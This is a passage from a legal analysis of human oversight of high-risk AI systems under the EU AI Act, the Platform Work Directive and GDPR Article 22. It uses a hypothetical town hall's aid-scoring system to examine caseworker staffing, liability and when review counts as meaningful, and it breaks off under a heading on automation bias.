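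None of this yet gives a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 14. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers only the quality management system, according to the *Horizon Scanner* (2026) of 2 December from the law firm Arthur Cox. A supplier could follow it and still have to prove separately that caseworkers can oversee the scores. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, that was close to completion in June. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists another draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, on oversight itself. Neither confers a presumption of conformity on its own.

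On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters for Article 14 because the choices the standards' drafters make about reaction times or residual risk will in practice help determine how much protection a family gets.

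The European Commission has also promised guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers, separate from its draft on classification. It does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. A supplier that wants to sell to town halls in December 2027 must make its main design decisions well before then, and for now it can work only from the Act, the draft standards and non-binding guides such as AESIA's.

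## What deployers owe the people who oversee

A well-designed system offers little protection if the town hall gives it to an untrained caseworker with no time to read the files. Article 26 therefore sets separate duties for deployers. Paragraph 2, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. What is "necessary" depends on the system and its use, so the same caseworker could be qualified to oversee one tool and not another.

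### Competence, training, authority and support

*Competence* includes knowing the subject well enough to judge the output. A town hall could test this by giving a caseworker ten files with the scores hidden and asking for a reasoned decision on each. If she cannot decide them, she has nothing to compare a score with. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly says in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a September 2025 paper on human oversight, that effective oversight of a system that reads MRI scans may require an expert in radiology.

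Training has to cover the particular system. A caseworker with twenty years' experience may know every aid rule but not that the software misreads irregular incomes. A deployer can test this simply by asking her which files the system tends to get wrong and what she does with them. The EDPS recommends that training include examples of wrong recommendations, the procedure for rejecting one and, depending on the context, which kind of error does more harm. In emergency aid, a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful grant, so caseworkers should check low scores most carefully.

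The EDPS gives an example from the Basque Country, where police and judges use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results, and in some cases followed them uncritically.

The caseworker has *authority* if she may override a score without a superior's consent. If her team leader must approve every departure from the score but no one has to approve an acceptance, accepting is always less work. A rule that a superior must sign all grants above a certain amount is less of a problem, because it applies whether or not she followed the score.

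Overseers can also lose their formal authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector should therefore read a caseworker's job description and also ask what happened to the last caseworker who overrode a score.

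*Support* covers what the overseer needs from the rest of the organisation, such as a technician who can explain a strange score and a manager who backs a justified override. Article 26(2) does not mention time, but time fits most naturally under support, and the test is whether she has enough of it to read the file.

Article 26(3) preserves a town hall's freedom to organise its own resources for the purpose of implementing the oversight measures. Because of that purpose, the freedom is a weak defence of staffing too low for anyone to carry out the measures.

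### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4, which applies to AI systems of every risk level, originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union explains in recital 8 of the amending regulation that the strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives.

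The change to Article 4 leaves Article 26(2) intact, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out. A town hall could probably satisfy Article 4 with a suitable course, even if one caseworker learned little from it. But Article 26(2) would bar it from assigning her to oversee the scores, because an overseer must actually have the necessary competence and training.

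### Two minutes per case

Suppose three caseworkers each spend seven hours a day reviewing scores, and 600 applications arrive daily. If they take no breaks and answer no calls, they have 1,260 minutes in total, or 2.1 minutes per case. If each of them spends one of those hours on calls and meetings, the average falls to 1.8 minutes.

The caseworker might take 15 seconds to open a file and read the score, a minute to read a two-page application form, and another minute to read three payslips. That adds up to 2 minutes and 15 seconds, which is already too long, and she has not read the family's covering letter. In the time available, she can check that the names match, that the income figure agrees with the latest payslip and that the score is not absurd. These checks would catch a misread digit but miss a relevant fact that appears only in the letter.

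The caseload also limits how often she can override a score. Suppose accepting a score takes one minute, while overriding it takes twelve because she has to study the whole file, call the family and write down her reasons. If the caseworkers override a share *r* of the scores, the average time per case is 1 + 11*r* minutes. With 2.1 minutes available per case, *r* can be at most 0.1, or 60 overrides a day. If 90 of the day's scores are wrong, at least 30 will go uncorrected even if the caseworkers notice every one.

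Giving every file ten minutes would take 100 hours a day and require 15 caseworkers. Dividing the time unevenly would require fewer. If the system recommends refusal in 120 cases and each gets eight minutes, 300 minutes remain for the other 480 cases, or about 38 seconds each. That may be reasonable where wrongful refusals are the main danger, but a family that the system wrongly ranks as less urgent would get almost no attention.

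The town hall could also let the system decide and have caseworkers review a sample. The EDPS accepts that sampling can be practical at high volumes, but notes that caseworkers find errors only after the decisions have taken effect and may miss errors outside the sample. It recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

The EDPS does not set a minimum review time, and a general minimum would make little sense because some judgments take longer than others. In its example, a reviewer needs less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. A deployer can still time a few careful reviews and check whether its staffing allows that much time for each case. If a careful review takes ten minutes and a town hall's rota allows two, the town hall can tell before it starts that its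 caseworkers can't review every case properly.

### Instructions, monitoring and the impact assessment

Under Article 26(1), the town hall must take technical and organisational measures to follow the supplier's instructions for use. These instructions can affect staffing. If they require five minutes of review per file, 600 files a day will take 50 hours to review, which requires at least eight caseworkers. The town hall should find out how much staff time the instructions require before it signs the contract.

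Deployers must also monitor the system, inform others of risks and suspend its use where necessary, as Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises. The duty to suspend can apply even if the town hall has followed the instructions. Overseers see only their own files and may not recognise when suspension is needed, so the town hall needs a way for caseworkers to report what they correct.

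The deployer also needs a way to process applications without the software. If the software were switched off, its three caseworkers could process 126 applications a day by hand, at ten minutes per file, and the backlog would grow by 474 a day. The head of social services would therefore be under pressure to keep a faulty system running.

Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Article 26*, and these can serve as evidence of how staff reviewed the outputs. Paragraph 8 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page also requires public authorities to check that the system is in the EU database. If it is not, they may not use it and must inform the provider or distributor.

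Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The European Parliament wanted this duty to cover all deployers, according to *Sorveglianza umana e diligenza nel controllo dell'algoritmo* (Zappalà, 2026), an article on Italian and EU labour law. The final text limits it to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that evaluate people for credit or insurance. A town hall must therefore assess its aid system, but a private company generally need not assess its recruitment tool.

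The assessment has to describe how the deployer will implement human oversight. A useful description would include the expected caseload, the time per file and who may override a score, because "a caseworker reviews every result" could describe a town hall with three caseworkers or one with fifteen. Zappalà argues that the findings should also reach the overseers, who need to know which anomalies to look for and when to intervene. If only the legal department reads about a risk for self-employed parents, the caseworkers are no better prepared to spot it.

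### Assumptions that fail in practice

The EDPS describes several common but false assumptions about oversight, though it expressly does not offer a legal interpretation. One false assumption is that a system will refer difficult cases to a person. If nobody has built a mechanism for referring cases, a system can be highly uncertain and still produce an ordinary-looking result. A town hall that plans its staffing around the cases the software flags may therefore be planning for the wrong ones.

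People can't always make up for a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, and its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it with confidence. Relying on human checks can also lead an organisation to put off testing and repairs.

Deployers also tend to assume that the people involved in oversight have real power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

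Even overseers with enough power and knowledge may work towards the wrong goal. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax data with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and often generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to internal policies and performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

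The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate several ways oversight can fail, so they do not show how often it fails. Some also involve systems without AI. Robodebt is more relevant to deployers because its central problem did not depend on a complex model, and better technology would not have removed the targets.

In light of such failures, the EDPS recommends that overseers have stable contracts, fair pay, healthy hours, sufficient time and suitable training, and that they be able to override a result without fearing explicit or implicit consequences. Article 26(2) expressly requires training, and its references to "authority" and "support" cover some of the other conditions. It doesn't expressly protect a caseworker whose manager moves her to another job because she disagrees with the system too often.

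### Stronger protection on digital labour platforms

Platform companies face stricter rules. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through apps or websites, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. Its oversight rules apply to systems that take *or support* decisions about the people who do this work, including the self-employed, so a platform cannot avoid them by describing its software as advisory.

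| Question | AI Act, Article 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may oversee? | People with the necessary competence, training and authority | The same, with authority expressly including overriding automated decisions |
| How many people? | No express rule | Enough for effective oversight and evaluation |
| Protection for overseers | No express rule | Against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work |
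| Regular evaluation | Monitoring of the system | Evaluation of the effects of decisions at least every two years, involving workers' representatives |

The staffing rule matters most when reviewers have too many cases. If three reviewers at a delivery company had to review 600 proposed account suspensions a day, an authority could ask directly whether three people were enough. In the town hall, the authority would have to derive a requirement for enough staff from the phrase "necessary support".

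Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It does not specify how carefully, so a platform might try to comply by having a reviewer approve suspensions with little scrutiny. Other provisions make this harder. Under Article 11, workers can get an explanation and discuss the decision with a competent contact person, and the platform must give written reasons for serious decisions. Workers can also use their right to human review to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. If the platform's evaluation finds that the system has infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent further such decisions, which can mean changing the system or ending its use.

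Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted three states that had done so (Estonia, Italy and Slovakia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) puts the final number at four, because Lithuania also met the deadline. It also reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. A law on employment status does not necessarily protect a reviewer who overrides an algorithm.

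Most governments had not notified the Commission of any national measures to implement the directive, according to a spokesperson quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Commission can now open infringement proceedings, which may end in fines. Human Rights Watch suggests that some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. Until a state implements the directive, a reviewer at a private platform there generally cannot enforce its protection against her employer, because directives bind member states, not private companies.

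### Whether the overseer can be blamed

The directive would not protect the town hall's caseworker, because a town hall is not a labour platform. The AI Act places no duties on her, but it does not stop her employer from disciplining her under national law for missing a wrong score.

The argument for holding her responsible is that employees have an ordinary duty to work with care. Checking scores is part of her job, and she is not doing it if she never opens the files. Zappalà sees Italy's public sector moving in this direction. A draft code of conduct from AgID, the national agency for digital administration, would require staff to understand the risks of bias and invented content, to check AI outputs continually and not to adopt them uncritically. Once such checks become a professional duty, neglecting them can lead to disciplinary or contractual liability and, for public employees, liability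 for financial loss to the state.

Zappalà accepts that oversight can become part of an employee's duties, but objects to starting with the employee's fault. Courts usually judge professional care against the established practice of an occupation, and overseers of AI systems don't yet have one that settles how deeply they must check or which anomalies they must recognise. A court would have to fall back on general ideas of diligence and good faith, and decide after the harm what the employee should have noticed. An opaque system could make her position worse, because the harder its reasoning is to reconstruct, the easier it is to claim that she was not critical enough.

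Zappalà therefore proposes that the employer must first prove that it took every organisational and technical measure that could reasonably be required to make oversight effective. A court can identify the employee's own share of the task and ask whether she neglected it only after the employer has proved this. The EDPS reaches a similar position by drawing on safety practice, where blaming the last person at the controls can hide faults in design, procedures and workload.

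The town hall with 600 cases a day would fail this test, since its caseworkers could not have read the files. A caseworker who had ten minutes per file, good training and full authority, but approved fifty scores without opening a single file, could still be liable. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the employer must prove before blaming an overseer than about whether an overseer can ever be at fault.

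Zappalà's order of proof seems fair where the employer controls the staffing, the software and the records. Its weakness is that the employer must have done "all" that could reasonably be required, and few organisations do. A careless employee might therefore escape liability by pointing to an omission that had nothing to do with her mistake. The argument also relies on the Italian Civil Code, and courts elsewhere may divide the burden of proof differently.

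How an employer assigns blame also affects how overseers decide. The EDPS notes that overseers may hesitate to override a recommendation because it could later prove correct. Accepting is safer for the caseworker, because a wrong acceptance can look like the system's mistake, while a wrong override is visibly her own. Zappalà finds that organisations often lack rules on when staff should depart from an output, how they should justify doing so and whose approval they need. The town hall could adopt such rules and promise not to penalise a caseworker for an override she made in good faith and explained in the file. That would give her some of the protection that the directive requires for reviewers on platforms.

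## Meaningful intervention and mechanical repetition told apart

If a caseworker accepts fifty scores without opening a file, the AI Act contains little about the resulting decisions. Under data protection law, they may count as decisions that no person made, even though her name is on every letter. That law already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk, and most rulings on when human review is meaningful have been made under it.

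### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although worded as a right, it works as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A solely automated decision with such effects is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Refusing someone a social benefit that the law grants is a legal effect, so the town hall's refusals can fall under the prohibition.

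Human review has two roles under Article 22 of the GDPR, as Lazcoz and de Hert explain in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2022). If someone meaningfully reviews the case before the decision takes effect, the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. If a contract or consent allows the system to decide alone, the affected person can demand human intervention afterwards. If a town hall offers human review only to families who appeal, its original refusals are therefore still solely automated, and each must fall under one of the exceptions.

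Lazcoz and de Hert argue that a token human act, such as a click, should not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Otherwise, any organisation could escape the prohibition by paying someone to press a button, and the article would give almost no protection. Some scholars have concluded from a 2014 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, on an older version of the rule, that light human involvement would be enough.

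The EU's data protection authorities also rejected the literal reading in their WP251 guidelines, last revised in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes the main passage. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the system only makes a recommendation and a person considers other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely automated. The guidelines are not binding, but the European Data Protection Board, the authorities' joint body, has endorsed them,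 and Dutch courts have used the guidelines' test.

In mechanical repetition, the decision depends only on the system's output, so the caseworker refuses every family with a score of 41, whatever the family wrote in its letter. In meaningful intervention, the decision also depends on everything else relevant to the case, such as the family's documents and what the parents say on the phone. Two families with the same score can then get different results because their circumstances differ.

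A review can fall short of meaningful intervention without being mechanical repetition. In one of the AEPD's examples, an algorithm predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, and a judge uses the prediction to help decide on parole. A prison officer cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision. If he studies the prisoner's whole record and concludes that the prediction is wrong, he has not repeated it mechanically, but his review is still not the meaningful intervention that Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

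### Matches among air passengers

The 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Ligue des droits humains* contains unusually detailed requirements for human reviewers. A Belgian human rights group had challenged Belgium's law on air passenger data, which implemented an EU directive. Airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which automatically compares them with databases and pre-determined criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must individually review any match "by non-automated means" before the unit may pass it to the police or another authority.

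According to Commission figures that the Court cited, individual review in 2018 and 2019 found that the system had wrongly identified at least five out of every six people it flagged. Officials who passed on every match would have reported all of those people without good reason. The review therefore changed results, although the figures do not include how many correct matches the officials dismissed.

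The Court upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and whether the automated processing discriminates. If the review produces nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on. The unit must also document the processing, including the individual review. An authority that later makes a decision about the passenger must, where applicable, prefer the result of the individual review to that of the automated processing.

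A match is therefore a reason to examine a passenger, but it cannot replace the examination. Likewise, the town hall could treat a low score as a reason to look closely at a family's income, not as proof that the family earns too much.

The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. This follows from the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined", so it is not a general ban on machine learning in public decisions. But the Court also gave a reason that applies more widely, which is that individual review may become redundant if nobody can understand why a program produced a match. A caseworker facing an opaque score is in a slightly better position, because she can ignore it and assess the family from the documents. But she cannot check the score itself, and if her manager expects her to justify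 every departure from it, she will struggle to explain what it got wrong.

The judgment concerned the continuous screening of all air passengers, which the Court considered a serious interference with privacy. A court might accept simpler rules for a benefits office, but it would be harder to argue that the office's reviewers need no criteria at all.

### The credit score that decides

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU (2023) had to decide who makes a decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their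 weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that the automated calculation of such a score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and the German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly before anyone at the bank had dealt with her application.

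The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information. A scoring company could then avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the last step to its customer.

The Court relied on how much the score determined the outcome and did not examine how carefully bank employees read loan applications. A person's formal power to decide differently is therefore weak evidence of meaningful intervention if low scores almost always lead to refusals. The Court did not specify how much reliance counts as "strongly", and the finding that low scores led to refusals in "almost all cases" shows only that reliance this extreme is enough.

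Unlike the bank, the town hall runs the scoring software itself and is responsible for both the score and the refusal. The gap between two organisations does not arise in the same way, so the SCHUFA judgment may not apply directly. It would apply more readily if the town hall bought finished scores from a regional agency that also served other towns. Even with a single organisation, though, a court could adopt the Court's point that a supposedly preparatory step can determine the outcome.

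### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement more closely on 4 April 2023, in three rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one ruling, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without contacting the drivers personally or hearing their side. The drivers lost much of their income. Uber described the deactivations as final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

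Uber claimed in its defence that members of a risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber also gave no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and temporary block, and then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

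The last paragraph of WageIndicator's summary contradicts this finding by stating that all cases involved meaningful human intervention. It is very probably mistaken, since Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected the "human in the loop" defence, and the barristers' chambers Fountain Court adds that the appeal court overturned the lower court on this point.

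The lower court had also required meaningful human intervention, so the two courts disagreed less about the test than about whether Uber's account satisfied it. The appeal court found a description of the team and its task insufficient without evidence of what its members had done. The ruling shows that a company may lose if it can't describe the review of particular cases, but it does not establish that nobody in Kraków ever looked at a file.

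*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings, explains that the drivers had also asked for information about other systems, including Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, its calculation of fares, and the scores used to estimate the probability of fraud. The court granted most of the requests but rejected one driver's. It held that people have a right to information about the logic of a decision only if the decision is solely automated, which gives companies another reason to claim that a person was involved. Metikoš would prefer a broader right, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision.

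In February 2025 the CJEU returned to automated credit checks in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. That judgment concerned the explanation a person can demand, so it did not settle how much human review is enough.

### What a reviewer must have and do

Together, these sources support five criteria, although they don't contain a single agreed list. The first is *access to the case file as well as the score*. WP251 refers to all the relevant data, and the AEPD includes information that the automated decision did not take into account. To catch the software's mistake of counting the lodger's wages as family income, the caseworker needs the payslip and the tenancy agreement, because a longer explanation of the score would only describe the mistake in more detail.

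The reviewer must have the *power to depart* from the output in practice. The AEPD would look for pressure on the reviewer, such as a limit on how many results staff may dispute or disadvantages for those who dispute them. Suppose the town hall allows each caseworker five overrides a week. A caseworker who has used all five by Friday has no more power over the next refusal than the prison officer has over the parole decision. Her decisions could therefore count as meaningful on Monday but solely automated on Friday, even if she worked equally carefully on both days.

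*Real consideration* means that she uses what is in the file. Nobody can observe this directly, but some working conditions rule it out. The AEPD imagines a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which means reading about 21 pages a minute for eight hours. The two minutes per case in the town hall may be enough for a family whose only document is a one-page pension statement, but they are not enough for a self-employed parent with a year of invoices.

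Timing separates the two roles of human review under Article 22. For a decision not to be solely automated, the reviewer must be able to act before the result affects the person. The AEPD mentions access to a flight, an event or a gym, where the effect can occur before anyone has time to intervene. Similarly, if a benefits office's software sends a refusal at 9:00 and the caseworker opens the file at 11:00, she may correct a solely automated decision, but she cannot turn the original refusal into a human one. The correction also comes too late to help if the family has already lost a flat because it could not show the landlord a grant letter.

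The criterion that the reviewer should have *reasons of her own* has the weakest legal basis. Article 22 does not require a caseworker to write any reasons. The requirement is an inference from WP251's reference to other factors and from *Ligue des droits humains*, where the result of individual review can prevail over the automated result only if it rests on something other than that result. Her reasons may match the system's. "The household earns €300 above the limit, as the last three payslips show" is her own reason if she has read the payslips, even if the software found the same €300. If she writes "The score is below 50", she is only repeating the system's result.

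A review that fails any of the first four criteria gives the system more influence than Article 22 allows a recommendation to have. Missing reasons make a review less credible but do not prove that it didn't happen, because a caseworker may have studied the file properly without writing anything down.

### Four difficult reviewers

A caseworker who carefully studies every file and agrees with every score makes the same decisions as one who repeats the scores mechanically. Her decisions are still meaningful if she would have decided differently had the documents been different. WP251's phrase "actual influence on the result" makes more sense as a test of whether her examination can affect the result than as a requirement that she sometimes change it. Under that requirement, the same careful work would count as meaningful only if the system made mistakes.

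A high rate of agreement with the scores is ambiguous. If 97 out of 100 scores are correct, a caseworker who catches every error agrees 97 times, while one who never opens a file agrees 100 times. The SCHUFA judgment weakens the careful caseworker's position, because the Court relied on how often low scores led to refusals. But a decision-maker who reaches the same result from the documents is not obviously *drawing* on the score. The better reading is that frequent agreement raises a suspicion of mechanical repetition, which the town hall can answer with evidence of how its caseworkers reached their decisions.

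Another caseworker *reviews only rejections* and lets every grant through unread. *Ligue des droits humains* partly supports this practice, because the individual review there applied only to positive matches, not to the many passengers the system never flagged. Her refusals can be meaningful decisions, but the grants remain solely automated, and under WP251 both entitlement to a social benefit and its denial are legal effects. The town hall therefore needs an exception for the grants, even though few families are likely to contest them.

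Some unread grants are also refusals in part or in effect. A family that applied for €900 and received €400 has good reason to want a person to review the missing €500, and so does a family that gets the full amount but ranks last in the queue. A caseworker who selects files by the word "rejected" would miss both. Reviewing only the refusals that families contest is an even weaker safeguard. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the objection that such a system burdens the affected people, not all of whom have the resources to mount a challenge, and leaves wrongful grants uncorrected.

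A third caseworker *overrides at random*. She rolls a ten-sided die for each file and reverses the score if she rolls a one. Her override rate of about 10% would look healthy in the town hall's statistics, and she does influence the results. Her decisions are literally not based solely on automated processing, since they also depend on the die, but they do not depend on anything in the families' files. If 97% of the recommendations were correct, her method would reduce the share of correct decisions to about 88%. Influence alone is therefore not enough for meaningful intervention, and a minimum quota of overrides would be a poor way to enforce Article 22.

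The same reasoning applies to a caseworker who reverses scores depending on whether she likes the family's surname. Her decisions depend on the file, but on a part the law does not allow her to use. The *x* in the definition must consist of relevant facts.

The hardest case is the caseworker who sees only information selected by the system. She has ten minutes and full authority, and she carefully reads a software-written summary that mentions the family's income but leaves out a letter about a sudden rent increase. She considers more than the score, but all her information has passed through the same system. If the system missed the letter when it calculated the score, it may well miss it again in the summary, so her agreement adds little.

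The caseworker need not read every page herself, since officials have long worked from colleagues' summaries. Whether her review is meaningful depends on who selects the information and whether she can go beyond it. If the town hall has decided in advance that every summary must show income, rent and household size, people have chosen the relevant facts. But if the software chooses which facts to present for each family, and tends to present those that support its score, the summary works more like an argument for the recommendation. Under WP251's standard, the caseworker should at least be able to open the originals, have time to do so, and check the facts on which the result depends, so a link to the full file would not be enough if nobody ever opened it.

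### Whether the AI Act forbids mechanical repetition

The AI Act does not expressly forbid an overseer from adopting an output without reading it. Whether its general wording has that effect is open to argument.

The case for prohibiting mechanical repetition starts with the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). If an overseer repeats every output, the oversight has no effect on the risks that Article 14(2) is meant to reduce. Article 14(4)(b) supports this reading, since making overseers aware of automation bias would serve little purpose if they were free to follow every result automatically. The ability to disregard or reverse an output under point (d) is useful only to someone who considers whether to use it. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, which they would not need if they only had to accept every output.

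The opposing reading relies on the verbs in Article 14, which requires that people *can* oversee the system and that the provider *enables* them to understand and override it. On this reading, a system can comply even if the people overseeing it never use these abilities. Lazcoz and de Hert similarly concluded that the Commission's 2021 proposal created duties for the design and development of systems "without imposing a particular type of intervention at the decision-making stage". The final text of Article 14 kept this approach.

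Two other features of the Act support the narrower reading. Article 14(5) requires two people to check each biometric match, so the legislators could have required a review of each result for other kinds of system too, but they did not. The Act can also permit a supervised benefits system to issue a refusal that nobody has looked at, so it would be odd if it prohibited one that a caseworker had approved without reading.

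The oddity disappears when we consider the whole oversight arrangement. A supplier whose system decides alone has to control the risk in another way, perhaps with automatic limits and close monitoring of refusals. If the supplier instead relies on a caseworker to examine each file, her examination is the safeguard, and there may be no other. A town hall that lets her click through the files without examining them removes the protection on which the design depends. It probably also breaches Article 26(1) if the instructions for use require her to examine each case.

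The most convincing answer therefore lies between the two readings. The AI Act does not prohibit every act of mechanical repetition, but where individual review is part of the oversight arrangement, the deployer must make real review possible and must not knowingly tolerate its absence. A town hall does not breach the Act because a caseworker with enough time skips one file, but it does if its rota makes skipping files unavoidable. It probably also breaches the Act if a manager learns from the logs that a caseworker opens none of her files and does nothing about it, since deployers must also monitor how the system operates.

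Article 26(2) can be read as governing only whom the deployer assigns, so that a town hall meets its duty once it has appointed a qualified person and given her support. On this reading, the duty would be met even if she did no actual overseeing, which fits badly with the Act's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks. No court can settle the point under Article 26 before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

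### Compliant with the Act, unlawful under the GDPR

Because the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, a town hall has to comply with both, and the results can differ in either direction:

| Situation in the town hall | Human oversight under the AI Act | Article 22 GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Good system, trained caseworkers with enough time, but one secretly accepts scores unread | Probably no breach, if the town hall monitors properly | Her decisions are solely automated |
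| Good system, but the rota leaves no time to read the files | Deployer probably in breach | Decisions without a real review are solely automated |
| Caseworkers study every file and can change every result, but the provider gave them no way to stop the system | Provider may be in breach | Decisions are not solely automated |
| System decides alone under close monitoring, and a national law with safeguards authorises this | Compliance possible | Decisions are solely automated but can be lawful |

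The first situation is the most awkward for a well-run town hall. It has bought a compliant system, trained its staff and allowed ten minutes per file, but one caseworker approves everything unread, so no human has considered the applications she handles. The town hall then needs an exception under Article 22(2) of the GDPR. A contract will not normally justify a decision on public aid. Consent is doubtful too, because a family that needs money for food can hardly refuse freely. The remaining exception is a law that authorises automated decisions and contains suitable safeguards. The town hall probably has no such law to rely on, since it never intended to automate anything.

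Article 22 protects the person affected by the decision, even if this may seem harsh on an employer that did everything the AI Act asks. Good training does not help a family whose caseworker ignored it. A town hall therefore cannot treat its supplier's declaration of conformity as proof that humans make its decisions.

The GDPR and the AI Act can also support each other. *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial en la asistencia sanitaria* (Lazcoz Moratinos, 2025), a study of AI in healthcare, finds that data protection law cannot guarantee human oversight over a system's whole life, even together with the rules on medical devices. The GDPR governs the hospital that uses a diagnostic system but has less authority over the company that designed its interface. A doctor can't weigh a case independently if the manufacturer has hidden the information she needs. The AI Act addresses the design stage,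 which makes meaningful intervention more achievable.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider package on digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when they are allowed, and would keep the three existing exceptions. The main change is that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead. Under WP251, by contrast, an organisation cannot rely on the contract exception if an effective and less intrusive method exists.

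The proposal is in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, so the adoption of that regulation in July 2026 did not change Article 22. The current wording applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt a new one.

The change would matter most to banks, insurers and other businesses that decide on contracts. It could reduce the number of token reviewers, because a bank that may openly automate loan decisions has less reason to pay someone to approve them unread. Applicants could demand human intervention after a refusal, but would no longer be entitled to it beforehand just because an employee could have made the decision. The town hall would gain little, because emergency aid does not depend on a contract. It would still need either a law that authorises automated refusals or caseworkers who read the files.

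## What the duty to stay aware of automation bias demands

Automation bias is the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. A caseworker can slide into it without deciding to. On Monday she reads each file before she looks at the score. The scores keep turning out right, and by Thursday she reads only enough of each file to see why the score makes sense. Under Article 14(4)(b), the supplier must provide the system in a way that enables her to "remain aware" of this tendency. The Act does not specify whether a sentence on the login screen would be enough.

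### From the cockpit to the benefits office

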